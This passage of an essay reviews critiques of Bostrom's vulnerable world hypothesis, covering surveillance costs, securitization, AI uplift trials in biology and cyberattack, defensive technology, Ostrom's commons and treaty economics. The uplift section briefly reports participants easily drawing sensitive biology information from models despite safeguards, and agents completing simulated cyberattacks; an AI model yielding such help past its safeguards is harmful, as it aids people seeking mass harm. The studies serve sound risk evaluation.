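A surveillance system that stops half of all attempts does more harm than good if repression more than doubles the number of attempts. A system that stops 99 percent still helps unless attempts rise more than a hundredfold. The vicious circle is therefore most dangerous when surveillance is oppressive but unreliable, as it might be for many years while a government is building it.

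Bostrom does not discuss this feedback. He treats the apocalyptic residual as a small group whose members are very hard to win over. Ćirković hopes that opponents of totalitarianism would be easier to deradicalize because their anger began as a moral objection. He admits that this is only an intuition, but it gives even a strict authority a reason to avoid needless cruelty.

### Who decides what humanity needs

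A different criticism concerns the effects of treating human survival as a security problem. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argued that governments should treat it as one. National security protects one state, often by threatening others, and Sears warned that this could worsen the dangers to humanity. He proposed a policy of "existential security" to protect humankind as a whole from threats of its own making.

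*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Under deterrence, states risk everyone's survival to protect their own. In one set of American war games about Taiwan that the paper cites, three of fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

Sears drew on a theory of international relations known as securitization. When leaders persuade people that something they value faces a threat to its existence, they gain permission for measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as secrecy, emergency powers and force. Sears hoped to use this effect to make governments take the gravest dangers seriously. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply with the same main title, credit him with making the idea of security explicit but see three problems with extending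 it to the whole species:

- Somebody has to speak for "humanity". In the past, powerful groups have excluded people they called savages, and have used violence in the name of civilization. The interests of a few strong states could pass for those of everyone.
- A threat is usually direct and close, such as an army at the border, while a risk is only the possibility of future harm. Emergency measures against a threat can end when it does, but risks never run out.
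- The habits of national security, with its enemies and emergency powers, developed to serve sovereign states. Moving them to the planetary level may bring in the idea of a world state without anyone arguing for it.

They fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite", and they regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where this thinking leads. Ćirković replies that they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the danger. But someone would still have to judge the size of the danger, and the judges might be the same people who would gain the emergency powers.

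Bostrom's text gives both sides some support. His case for preventive policing covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns. But he adds that this majority should include domestic "stakeholders" weighted by their power, and that his argument does not strictly require "only fully legitimate means". These remarks describe what would be enough to prevent devastation, not what he thinks is right, but they show that an authority could meet his requirement while ignoring the wishes of most weak countries.

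A world without a global authority also has security elites. National governments already make decisions about nuclear war for people in other countries, who have no vote. Lewis-Jones argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest, and favours arrangements in which rivals seek safety together. These would avoid giving emergency powers to a world body, but they depend on an agreement between the governments that now rely on deterrence.

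### Lerner's legal case

*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) adds a lawyer's objections to global governance as a response to existential threats. Lerner wrote before Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis, so he argues against the broader claim that global dangers need global solutions. He starts from the Bible story in which God scatters the builders of a great tower, and suggests humanity may be safer divided.

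His first objection is that countries have different interests even when they face a shared danger. The residents of Yakutsk in Siberia, where the average January temperature is −38°C, may not see global warming as urgent. States also expect to gain from research on AI and nanotechnology. These differences are a sound reason to expect slow negotiations, but they are also why Bostrom asks for an authority strong enough to overcome them.

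Lerner's second worry is groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to conform to what they take to be its consensus. He recalls that in 1973 Israeli intelligence did not expect an attack even though enemy troops were gathering at the border. A single world body might suppress the one analyst who noticed a new danger. It might also devote its resources to the wrong danger.

Separate teams can do better, and Lerner gives the arithmetic. If ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

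1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

This works for what Hirshleifer called best-shot goods, such as finding a vaccine or a way to deflect an asteroid. For weakest-link goods, the same calculation gives the chance of disaster rather than success. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. Lerner's favourite examples, including the race to the Moon and NASA's search for asteroids, are all best-shot goods, while Bostrom is mostly concerned with weakest-link goods.

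The legal argument centers on accountability. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove the officials of a vague network of global institutions, or even whose votes should count. Lerner fears that such officials would override dissenters because they believed they were saving humanity, and he also thinks a worldwide body would be too large to act decisively. These fears are compatible because an institution can take years to agree on a plan and still treat its opponents ruthlessly.

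Lerner's main evidence that accountable governments act better is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The project was fast, but it is an odd example of democratic control because it was so secret that Harry Truman learned its full details only after he became president, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. It also created one of the dangers that Lerner wants nations to manage.

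His own remedy is also uncertain. He doubts that scientists will obey voluntary codes when breaking them brings money and fame, yet he later recommends one for AI, modelled on the guidelines biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

### The costs of surveillance under good rulers

The surveillance would do harm even if honest officials ran it, most people had voted for it, and nobody abused it. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to form new ideas, because they try out unpopular thoughts alone or among friends before they defend them in public. Constant observation pushes them toward conventional ideas. Hiding the cameras would not solve this, since the secret would probably come out, and secret records make blackmail more likely.

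Bostrom concedes most of the point. He expects that people who believed everything was on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He also thinks that surveillance could increase trust by making crime rare. The Effective Altruism Forum essay criticizing his case for surveillance questions this, partly because much of the value of trusting someone comes from being unable to check on them. People might both worry less about strangers and confide less in friends.

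Even very accurate surveillance software would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder, and that each year the software flags 99 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Chemists, crime novelists and angry teenagers would be flagged far more often than most other people, and many of them would learn to avoid subjects that might attract suspicion.

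A false sense of safety could be worse, because more people might die. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would kill 300 million people, or an average of 3 million deaths a year. Surveillance halves the chance, but governments then stop paying for vaccines and protective equipment, so an attack would kill 900 million. The average rises to 4.5 million. These numbers are only an illustration. Governments would not have to drop their other defences, but the Forum essay predicts that many would, and it recommends several overlapping protections so that one failure is not fatal. It adds that the surveillance system would give attackers a new target, because an attacker with a job inside it could do great harm.

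### Which objections apply to a limited agency

Most of these critics imagine a very powerful institution. The table applies their arguments to a world surveillance state and to a narrower agency that inspects one technology but has no army, police or power to tax.

| Objection | World surveillance state | Agency for one technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Crushes dissent** | Yes | No, it lacks the means |
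| **Blocks useful inventions** | Yes, in any field | Only in its own field |
| **Builds dangerous weapons** | Likely | Only if it does its own weapons research |
| **Serves special interests** | Yes | Yes, especially the industry it inspects |
| **Radicalizes people** | Perhaps many | Probably few |
| **Suffers from groupthink** | Yes | Yes, but outsiders can criticize it |
| **Discourages free thought** | Among everyone | Among the researchers it watches |
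| **Creates a false sense of safety** | Yes | Yes |

The objections about competence apply to almost any authority, while those about violence and repression apply mainly to one with unlimited powers. Tabarrok partly accepts this distinction. He thinks modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk, and gives the monitoring of nuclear weapons as an example.

A weak authority also has drawbacks, however, because some states may ignore its bans. Tabarrok points out that if governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, would obey, but North Korea probably would not. The ban would then hold back peaceful uses more than dangerous ones. A stronger authority could correct this by forcing everyone to comply, but the other objections would apply to it more strongly.

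How narrow an agency can remain also depends on what it has to inspect. Uranium plants are large and few, but Lerner observes that inspectors could not control cheap experiments by individuals or small groups without wide powers of investigation. If anyone with an ordinary laboratory could make a deadly pathogen, an agency for that one technology might have to enter thousands of buildings and watch the people inside, and many of the objections to a surveillance state would also apply to it.

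## The view that protection does not need a central authority

Many critics of a global authority think the world could protect itself without one. Some doubt that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Others accept the danger but expect better defences, or cooperation among many smaller institutions, to contain it.

### Hanson's missing data series

In a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's working paper. Many people in the technology industry were warning that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking. Hanson was sceptical because he had yet to see a data series with such a trend for any of these harms.

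He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of how many people different weapons could theoretically kill. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

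Lethality per dollar is the wrong measure for some attackers. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build. Similarly, a computer program may cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy.

Hanson also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. His claim is too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing an airliner, though an arsonist in a crowded ancient city might have killed as many.

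The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world has already become much more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a sudden jump. The heaviest bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tons until August 1945, when the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, a jump that nobody could have predicted from a chart of earlier bombs.

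Hanson also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. He worries that some unlikely but extreme scenarios support more governance and others support less, and that weighing them against each other may be very hard. He would rather improve governance in general.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

If Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is true, a black ball is extremely unlikely and ordinary laws are enough. Governments can ban particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, and leave basic research alone. Nielsen believed this for most of his life, but he now doubts that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

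He thinks people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly world by default, and finds that many of them refuse to discuss the assumption, which amounts to accepting it without an argument. Their guesses also depend on their training. Physicists, unlike most economists, have often seen simple rules produce enormous surprises, such as nuclear chain reactions.

Nobody can test either hypothesis directly, because both concern every technology that people might invent. Nielsen treats them as the ends of a continuum. He adds that a technology's danger depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, so a vulnerable world might become a friendlier one without any change in who governs it.

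### Whether AI helps novices in biology

A narrower, testable question is whether AI is giving more people the means to do great harm. Under Sotos's formula, a tool that doubled the number of people with those means would halve civilization's median survival time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

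Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a tenfold effect very unlikely but cannot rule out a doubling.

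This result surprised most experts and professional forecasters, according to a trial co-author writing for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. Several lowered their estimates of the risk. The co-author also warns that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, so the result was already becoming outdated when it appeared.

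Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

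Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, explains only part of the gap. They reread the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the laboratory tasks, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original trial recorded 56 people with AI as getting this step right, of whom 12 (21 percent) went on to succeed. But only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 / 29). Bad advice from the AI had misled many of the others. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

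Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Like Rodriguez, they write for SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks. A new trial might well find a larger effect, but that is still a prediction.

Two developers have run their own studies of attack planning. In Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological weapons. It also counted any attack with at least 100 casualties, a threshold millions of times lower than Bostrom's 15 percent of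 humanity.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with a rival's, and concludes that neither gave novices meaningful help in planning how to make a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and a small trial that detects no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

### Whether AI helps novices in cyberattack

Cyberattacks require no manual skill, and AI has lowered the barrier to them much faster. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial for the British government between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave 157 people of varying skill three simulated attacks and let half the participants use AI. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack,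 AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

A few months later the same group gave the challenges to AI agents, which can run programs themselves instead of only giving advice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models from April 2026 solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person directing the agents needed no knowledge of hacking. RAND, the research organization behind both studies, published the trial of human participants in May 2026. That trial was a fair test of 2025 chatbots, but newer models had already made its results out of date by then.

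A data series now exists, though it is not quite the one Hanson asked for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold each year, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Keeping the best models from the public gives only brief protection, because AISI also found that a Chinese model anyone can download had matched the cyber abilities of a leading American model released five months earlier.

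These figures measure what AI can do, whereas Hanson asked about the harm that small groups do. The simulated systems had no defenders, but real companies can use the same AI to find and repair their weaknesses. Hanson's doubts about ability are much weaker than they were in 2018, at least for computers. His doubts about damage are still reasonable, and these studies come nowhere near showing that a few people could devastate civilization.

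### Speeding up protection

Any researcher, investor or legislator can follow Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002, without a world authority. He suggests working on better detection of disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, and being cautious about speeding up the development of tools that make dangerous research easier, such as DNA synthesis machines.

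Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that favour defenders over attackers, and prefers those that don't concentrate power in a government or company. Secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air are typical examples.

Defences like these can work without anyone identifying the attacker. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would infect three others. If better ventilation prevents half of those infections and a vaccine prevents half of the rest, each person infects only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. A country can adopt these defences without its neighbours' permission, and its safety then depends much less on the world's worst laboratory. But if each person would otherwise infect ten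 others, they would still infect 2.5 with the same measures in place, and the virus would keep spreading.

Protective technologies also need funding. Nielsen points out that much of safety is a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to change this. He suggests, among other things, taxing dangerous technology. Suppose a company can earn $10 million from a risky tool that imposes $8 million of expected harm on other people, or $6 million from a protective one. A tax equal to the expected harm would cut its profit from the risky tool to $2 million, so the company would make the protective one instead.

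But no government has a selfish reason to set the tax that high. A government whose citizens bear 5 percent of the harm will charge only $400,000, and the company will still choose the risky tool. Taxes can align a company's interests with its country's, but they don't solve the collective action problem among countries.

### Tabarrok's argument for antidotes

Tabarrok goes further and argues that faster progress of nearly every kind makes the world safer. He thinks almost every dangerous technology has an antidote, another technology that makes it tolerable. Cheap vaccines or stronger immune systems could protect people from engineered viruses. Even "easy nukes" might be survivable if people had blast-resistant buildings, or fast vehicles that let them live far apart. Greater wealth would also help people afford protection.

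He argues that harmless inventions outnumber black balls by at least 500 million to one, so an antidote for each black ball almost certainly exists. But the number of harmless inventions is little evidence that any of them would stop a particular weapon. He also assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which is false if attackers have a permanent advantage.

If the antidotes exist, Tabarrok gives two reasons to hurry. One is that drawing many balls from the urn at once makes a black ball and its antidote more likely to come out together. The effect is modest. Suppose the urn contains 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time at random, the black ball comes out before its antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it still comes out in an earlier handful about 45 percent of the time. That chance falls to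 about 25 percent only if they draw 50 at a time.

His other reason is that faster progress shortens the wait if the antidote comes second. The table shows the chance of disaster before the antidote arrives, for a 20-year wait at the normal pace and a 10-year wait at double the pace.

| Assumption | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have a 2% chance of causing disaster each year** | 33% | 18% |
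| **The same, but installing the antidote takes five more years at either pace** | 40% | 26% |
| **The danger is from accidents, and twice as much research doubles the yearly chance to 4%** | 33% | 34% |
| **Attackers have a 50% chance each year** | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **The first experiment has a 10% chance of destroying everything** | 10% | 10% |

Speed helps a lot in the first case, where disaster is unlikely in any one year. It doesn't help in the last case, because the first use comes before anyone can work on an antidote, and it hardly helps if attackers are eager or if the research itself is dangerous. Even when speed works, it reduces the risk from one known danger, while faster progress would also bring other black balls sooner.

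Tabarrok accepts that individuals should avoid obviously dangerous work, but he distrusts government attempts to steer research. Regulators often cannot tell what a discovery will lead to, and a broad ban may block protective discoveries along with dangerous ones. Research on cheaper vaccine production, for example, might also make pathogens easier to produce. This is a good argument for narrow bans, but not for speeding up work whose main use is plainly destructive.

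### Mapping technologies in advance

Ćirković's proposal to map possible technologies would make such bans more precise. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows the inventions a player needs before each new one. He compares the task to repairing a car. The owner sees thousands of mysterious parts, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

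Researchers could start with exploratory engineering, or working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. They could add patent analysis, surveys of experts and computer models that rank technologies by several criteria. Engineers have already used some of these methods in aerospace. The results might only be probabilities, but governments could still use them to decide where to look.

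Ćirković answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by listing famous people who wrongly called something impossible. Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what distant stars were made of, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples support the objection at least as much as they rebut it, because Wright knew more about aeroplanes than almost anyone and still failed to predict what they would be able to do.

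A good map would also help anyone who wanted a black ball to find one. Nielsen says that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies. Even after researchers had identified a black ball, every country capable of developing it would still have to refrain from doing so. Ćirković presents mapping as an addition to Bostrom's remedies, which seems right, since it gives better information to whoever has to act.

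### Ostrom's self-governing commons

Elinor Ostrom's work is the best evidence that people can protect shared resources without a central authority. She studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that their users had often managed them successfully for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The local official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine, so he had a good reason to look for cheating.

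Many other communities failed. Ostrom compared the two groups and identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet. The left column of the table is based on her list, and *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* contains the beginning of that list. The right column applies the conditions to rival states and dangerous technology.

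| Condition | Among rival states |
|---|---|
| **It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends** | Possible for uranium or AI chips, but not for knowledge |
| **Rules fit local conditions, and burdens match benefits** | Difficult, because the leading states would give up most |
| **Most people affected can help change the rules** | Usually fails, because a few powerful states decide for everyone |
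| **Monitors answer to the users** | Fails where military secrets are involved |
| **Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences** | Fails if the first offence is catastrophic |
| **Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply** | Fails when a great power ignores the ruling |
| **Higher authorities let users make their own rules** | Holds, because states have no higher authority |
| **Large systems consist of smaller ones in several layers** | Possible, through national, regional and global bodies |

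The failure of gradual penalties is the most serious. A herdsman who adds one cow too many to a shared pasture does slight damage, so his neighbours can begin with a warning and stay on good terms with him. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a warning after the first offence would come too late.

The paper *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that findings from villages also apply to international cooperation, because many of the problems have the same underlying logic. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines successful local cooperation. The argument from villages is convincing for ocean fish and most forms of pollution. It is less convincing for Type-1 vulnerabilities because, unlike fishermen, who want there to be fish next year, members of the apocalyptic residual want to destroy the shared good.

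In *Design Principles for Global Commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that Ostrom's conditions carry over to emerging technologies to a considerable degree but need some changes and additions. In particular, he wanted to add self-governing institutions outside government to the usual choice of treaties, national regulation and market incentives. In DNA synthesis, for example, a group of companies has voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences since 2009, without any treaty. But a customer they turn away can look for a company that doesn't check.

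### Polycentric governance

Ostrom later argued against waiting for a single global solution to climate change. She favoured polycentric governance, in which cities, regions, countries and international bodies all make rules and none has the final say over everything. Many measures that reduce emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower heating bills, so some places will act before others. They can try different methods and copy what works, and their example may build trust. Ostrom acknowledged that some places would still free-ride, and that polluting industries might move to them.

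This suits climate change because every cut in emissions helps. If places responsible for 60 percent of emissions cut theirs by half, the world's emissions fall by 30 percent, provided that emissions elsewhere don't rise. Preventing the release of a pathogen is harder. In the earlier example of 190 states that are each 99 percent reliable, the chance of no release anywhere is about 15 percent. If 60 percent of the states became perfectly reliable, it would rise to about 47 percent (0.99⁷⁶). That is a large improvement for a voluntary effort, but it would still leave an intolerable risk of about 53 percent.

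A polycentric system is less prone to the groupthink that Lerner feared in a single world body, and a bad rule in one country doesn't bind the rest. But it also lets a reckless laboratory choose the country with the weakest rules. Having many rule-makers is therefore better only if everyone making the same mistake is a greater danger than somebody refusing to cooperate.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom supports many of these measures but thinks they cover only some vulnerabilities. Protective technology fails where attack is permanently easier than defence, and voluntary cooperation fails where a single defector can cause catastrophe. He asks for a general ability to survive black balls, including ones nobody has predicted.

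The reply is strongest for "easy nukes". No defense works against a nuclear explosion the way ventilation and vaccines work against disease, and the first attack would come long before every city could be rebuilt to withstand one. The reply is also strong for "safe first strike", because a defensive technology can do harm there. A missile shield that could never stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 50 that an enemy had left after a surprise attack. A government with such a shield would have less to fear from striking first, and its rival would know this.

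The reply is weaker in other cases. Cheap clean energy could prevent much of the harm in a case like "worse global warming" without making anyone obey a world body, and good defences might be enough against many pathogens. A central authority could also overlook a hidden danger as easily as anyone else.

Decentralized measures can also reduce how much a central authority would add. In the earlier example, the hypothesis had a 10 percent chance of being true, and new powers halved the risk of devastation, lowering it by 5 percentage points. If better defences and voluntary rules had already removed 60 percent of that risk, the same powers would lower it by only 2 points, while their potential for tyranny would be unchanged.

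## How well states have protected shared goods by treaty

If sovereign states can contain dangerous technologies by treaty, the case for a stronger authority is much weaker. Their record is mixed. The table compares four important attempts.

| | Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Kyoto and Paris (climate) | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive to defect** | Small, since substitutes are fairly cheap | Large, since fossil fuels are so useful | Large for a state that fears attack | Small for most states |
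| **Ability to detect** | Good, from air samples | Good, from fuel statistics | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Very poor |
| **Punishment** | Loss of trade | None that works | Sanctions, or attack by another state | A complaint to the Security Council |
| **Result** | About 98 percent of the chemicals phased out | Emissions still rising | Nine nuclear states | At least one huge secret programme |

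### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and every country eventually joined the agreement. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, reports that 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

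At its worst, the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO 2026). The average for 1990 to 2010 was 50.1 million. Weather partly explains the mild 2025 season, but the ozone layer is recovering.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thinks conditions were unusually favourable for the Montreal Protocol. Ozone loss harmed every country, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. But the treaty also changed the incentives. Rich countries paid poor ones for the cost of complying, about $2.3 billion by 2007, and members agreed not to trade CFCs or products containing them with non-members.

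The trade ban became a stronger threat as more countries joined the treaty. At first, a country that stayed out could still sell its refrigerators to most of the world, but each new member was another market it could lose. The threat was credible because a ban would benefit members by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never had to impose the ban on non-members. According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, when Russia, a member, threatened to break the rules, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough.

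Scientists have also detected violations, though slowly. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began rising again around 2013. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, based on air samples, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, so the next violation may be harder to find. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

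### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Nearly every industry emits greenhouse gases, so cutting them is much more expensive than replacing CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent by 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it. The economist William Nordhaus writes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the original design would have covered 63 percent of the world's 1990 emissions, but the protocol covered barely a fifth by 2012.

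The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target was nearly useless. A country that exceeded its target by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next target required its consent, so it could demand a generous one or leave the treaty. Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target in 2005, and it withdrew in 2011.

Barrett contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, which relied on offenders to punish themselves, with a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute in which the injured party could punish the offender. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs, which the WTO ruled illegal. WTO rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, so it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida oranges. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

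Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, though the United States left for the second time in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Existing policies would lead to roughly 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is less than forecasters expected before the agreement. Cheap solar panels may have contributed as much to that improvement as the agreement did.

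The ozone treaty has arguably done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, because the CFCs it restricts are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. In 2016 its members extended it to another group of greenhouse gases, and this extension should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

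### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

No outside power enforces a treaty, so it lasts only if each member prefers to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two mathematical models to show how restrictive this condition is. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a numerical example.

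In a simple model, ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because any further unit would cost it more than 10. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each member cuts 120 units if the treaty has three members and 400 if it has ten.

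| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty with four members would not last, because each member gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 if it left and the other three stayed. With three members, no country gains by leaving, since it gets 4,600 either way. The treaty therefore has three members and achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain. If there were 190 such countries, three would still join, and they would achieve about 0.03 percent of the possible gain.

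A penalty for leaving could hold a larger group together. In this example, keeping the fourth member in would take a penalty of just over 600, and keeping the tenth would take more than 12,600. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains, because large cuts strongly tempt countries to leave. Penalties severe enough to keep them in are often not credible, since they also hurt the countries that impose them.

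Governments can get every country to join a treaty if it demands very little. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) compares the Kyoto Protocol, which ended with 37 countries committed to binding emissions cuts, with the Paris Agreement, which has 195 signatories and no binding targets. Wide membership is therefore poor evidence that a treaty is working.

Barrett's argument also weakens one solution to the collective action problem. In the earlier example, ten states each paid 4 for a measure worth 1 to every state, and they kept cooperating because all of them would stop contributing for good if one stayed out. But states can renegotiate. If one stayed out, the other nine would each gain 5 by continuing without it and nothing by stopping, so the threat to stop for good is hard to believe.

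But the limit of three members depends on the model's assumptions. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that even three countries can't sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can on others. Harstad also describes models in which countries think further ahead. Suppose a country that leaves can't return, and everyone foresees who will leave next. A member of a group of five then knows that if it left, the remaining four would shrink to three. It would get 6,200 outside instead of 7,000 inside, so it stays. A group of eight is stable for the same reason and achieves 76 percent of the possible gain.

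Kyoto's history fits the more pessimistic version better. When the United States rejected the protocol, the other countries continued with weaker commitments, after Canada and Japan had demanded easier terms. Abandoning the protocol might have made the United States reconsider.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a way to punish free-riders without a world authority. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country that stayed out would save the cost of cutting emissions but lose some of its trade.

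Nordhaus tested the plan in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tonne, a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10 percent. When he started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, their coalition collapsed.

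*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour 2025) compares such a club with border taxes on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. The border taxes achieved only 3.4 percent of the reduction that ideal worldwide carbon pricing would bring. A club achieved 33 to 68 percent, depending on whether it started with the EU alone or also included the United States and China. The EU's own carbon border charge, which has applied since January 2026, is closer to the border taxes than to the club.

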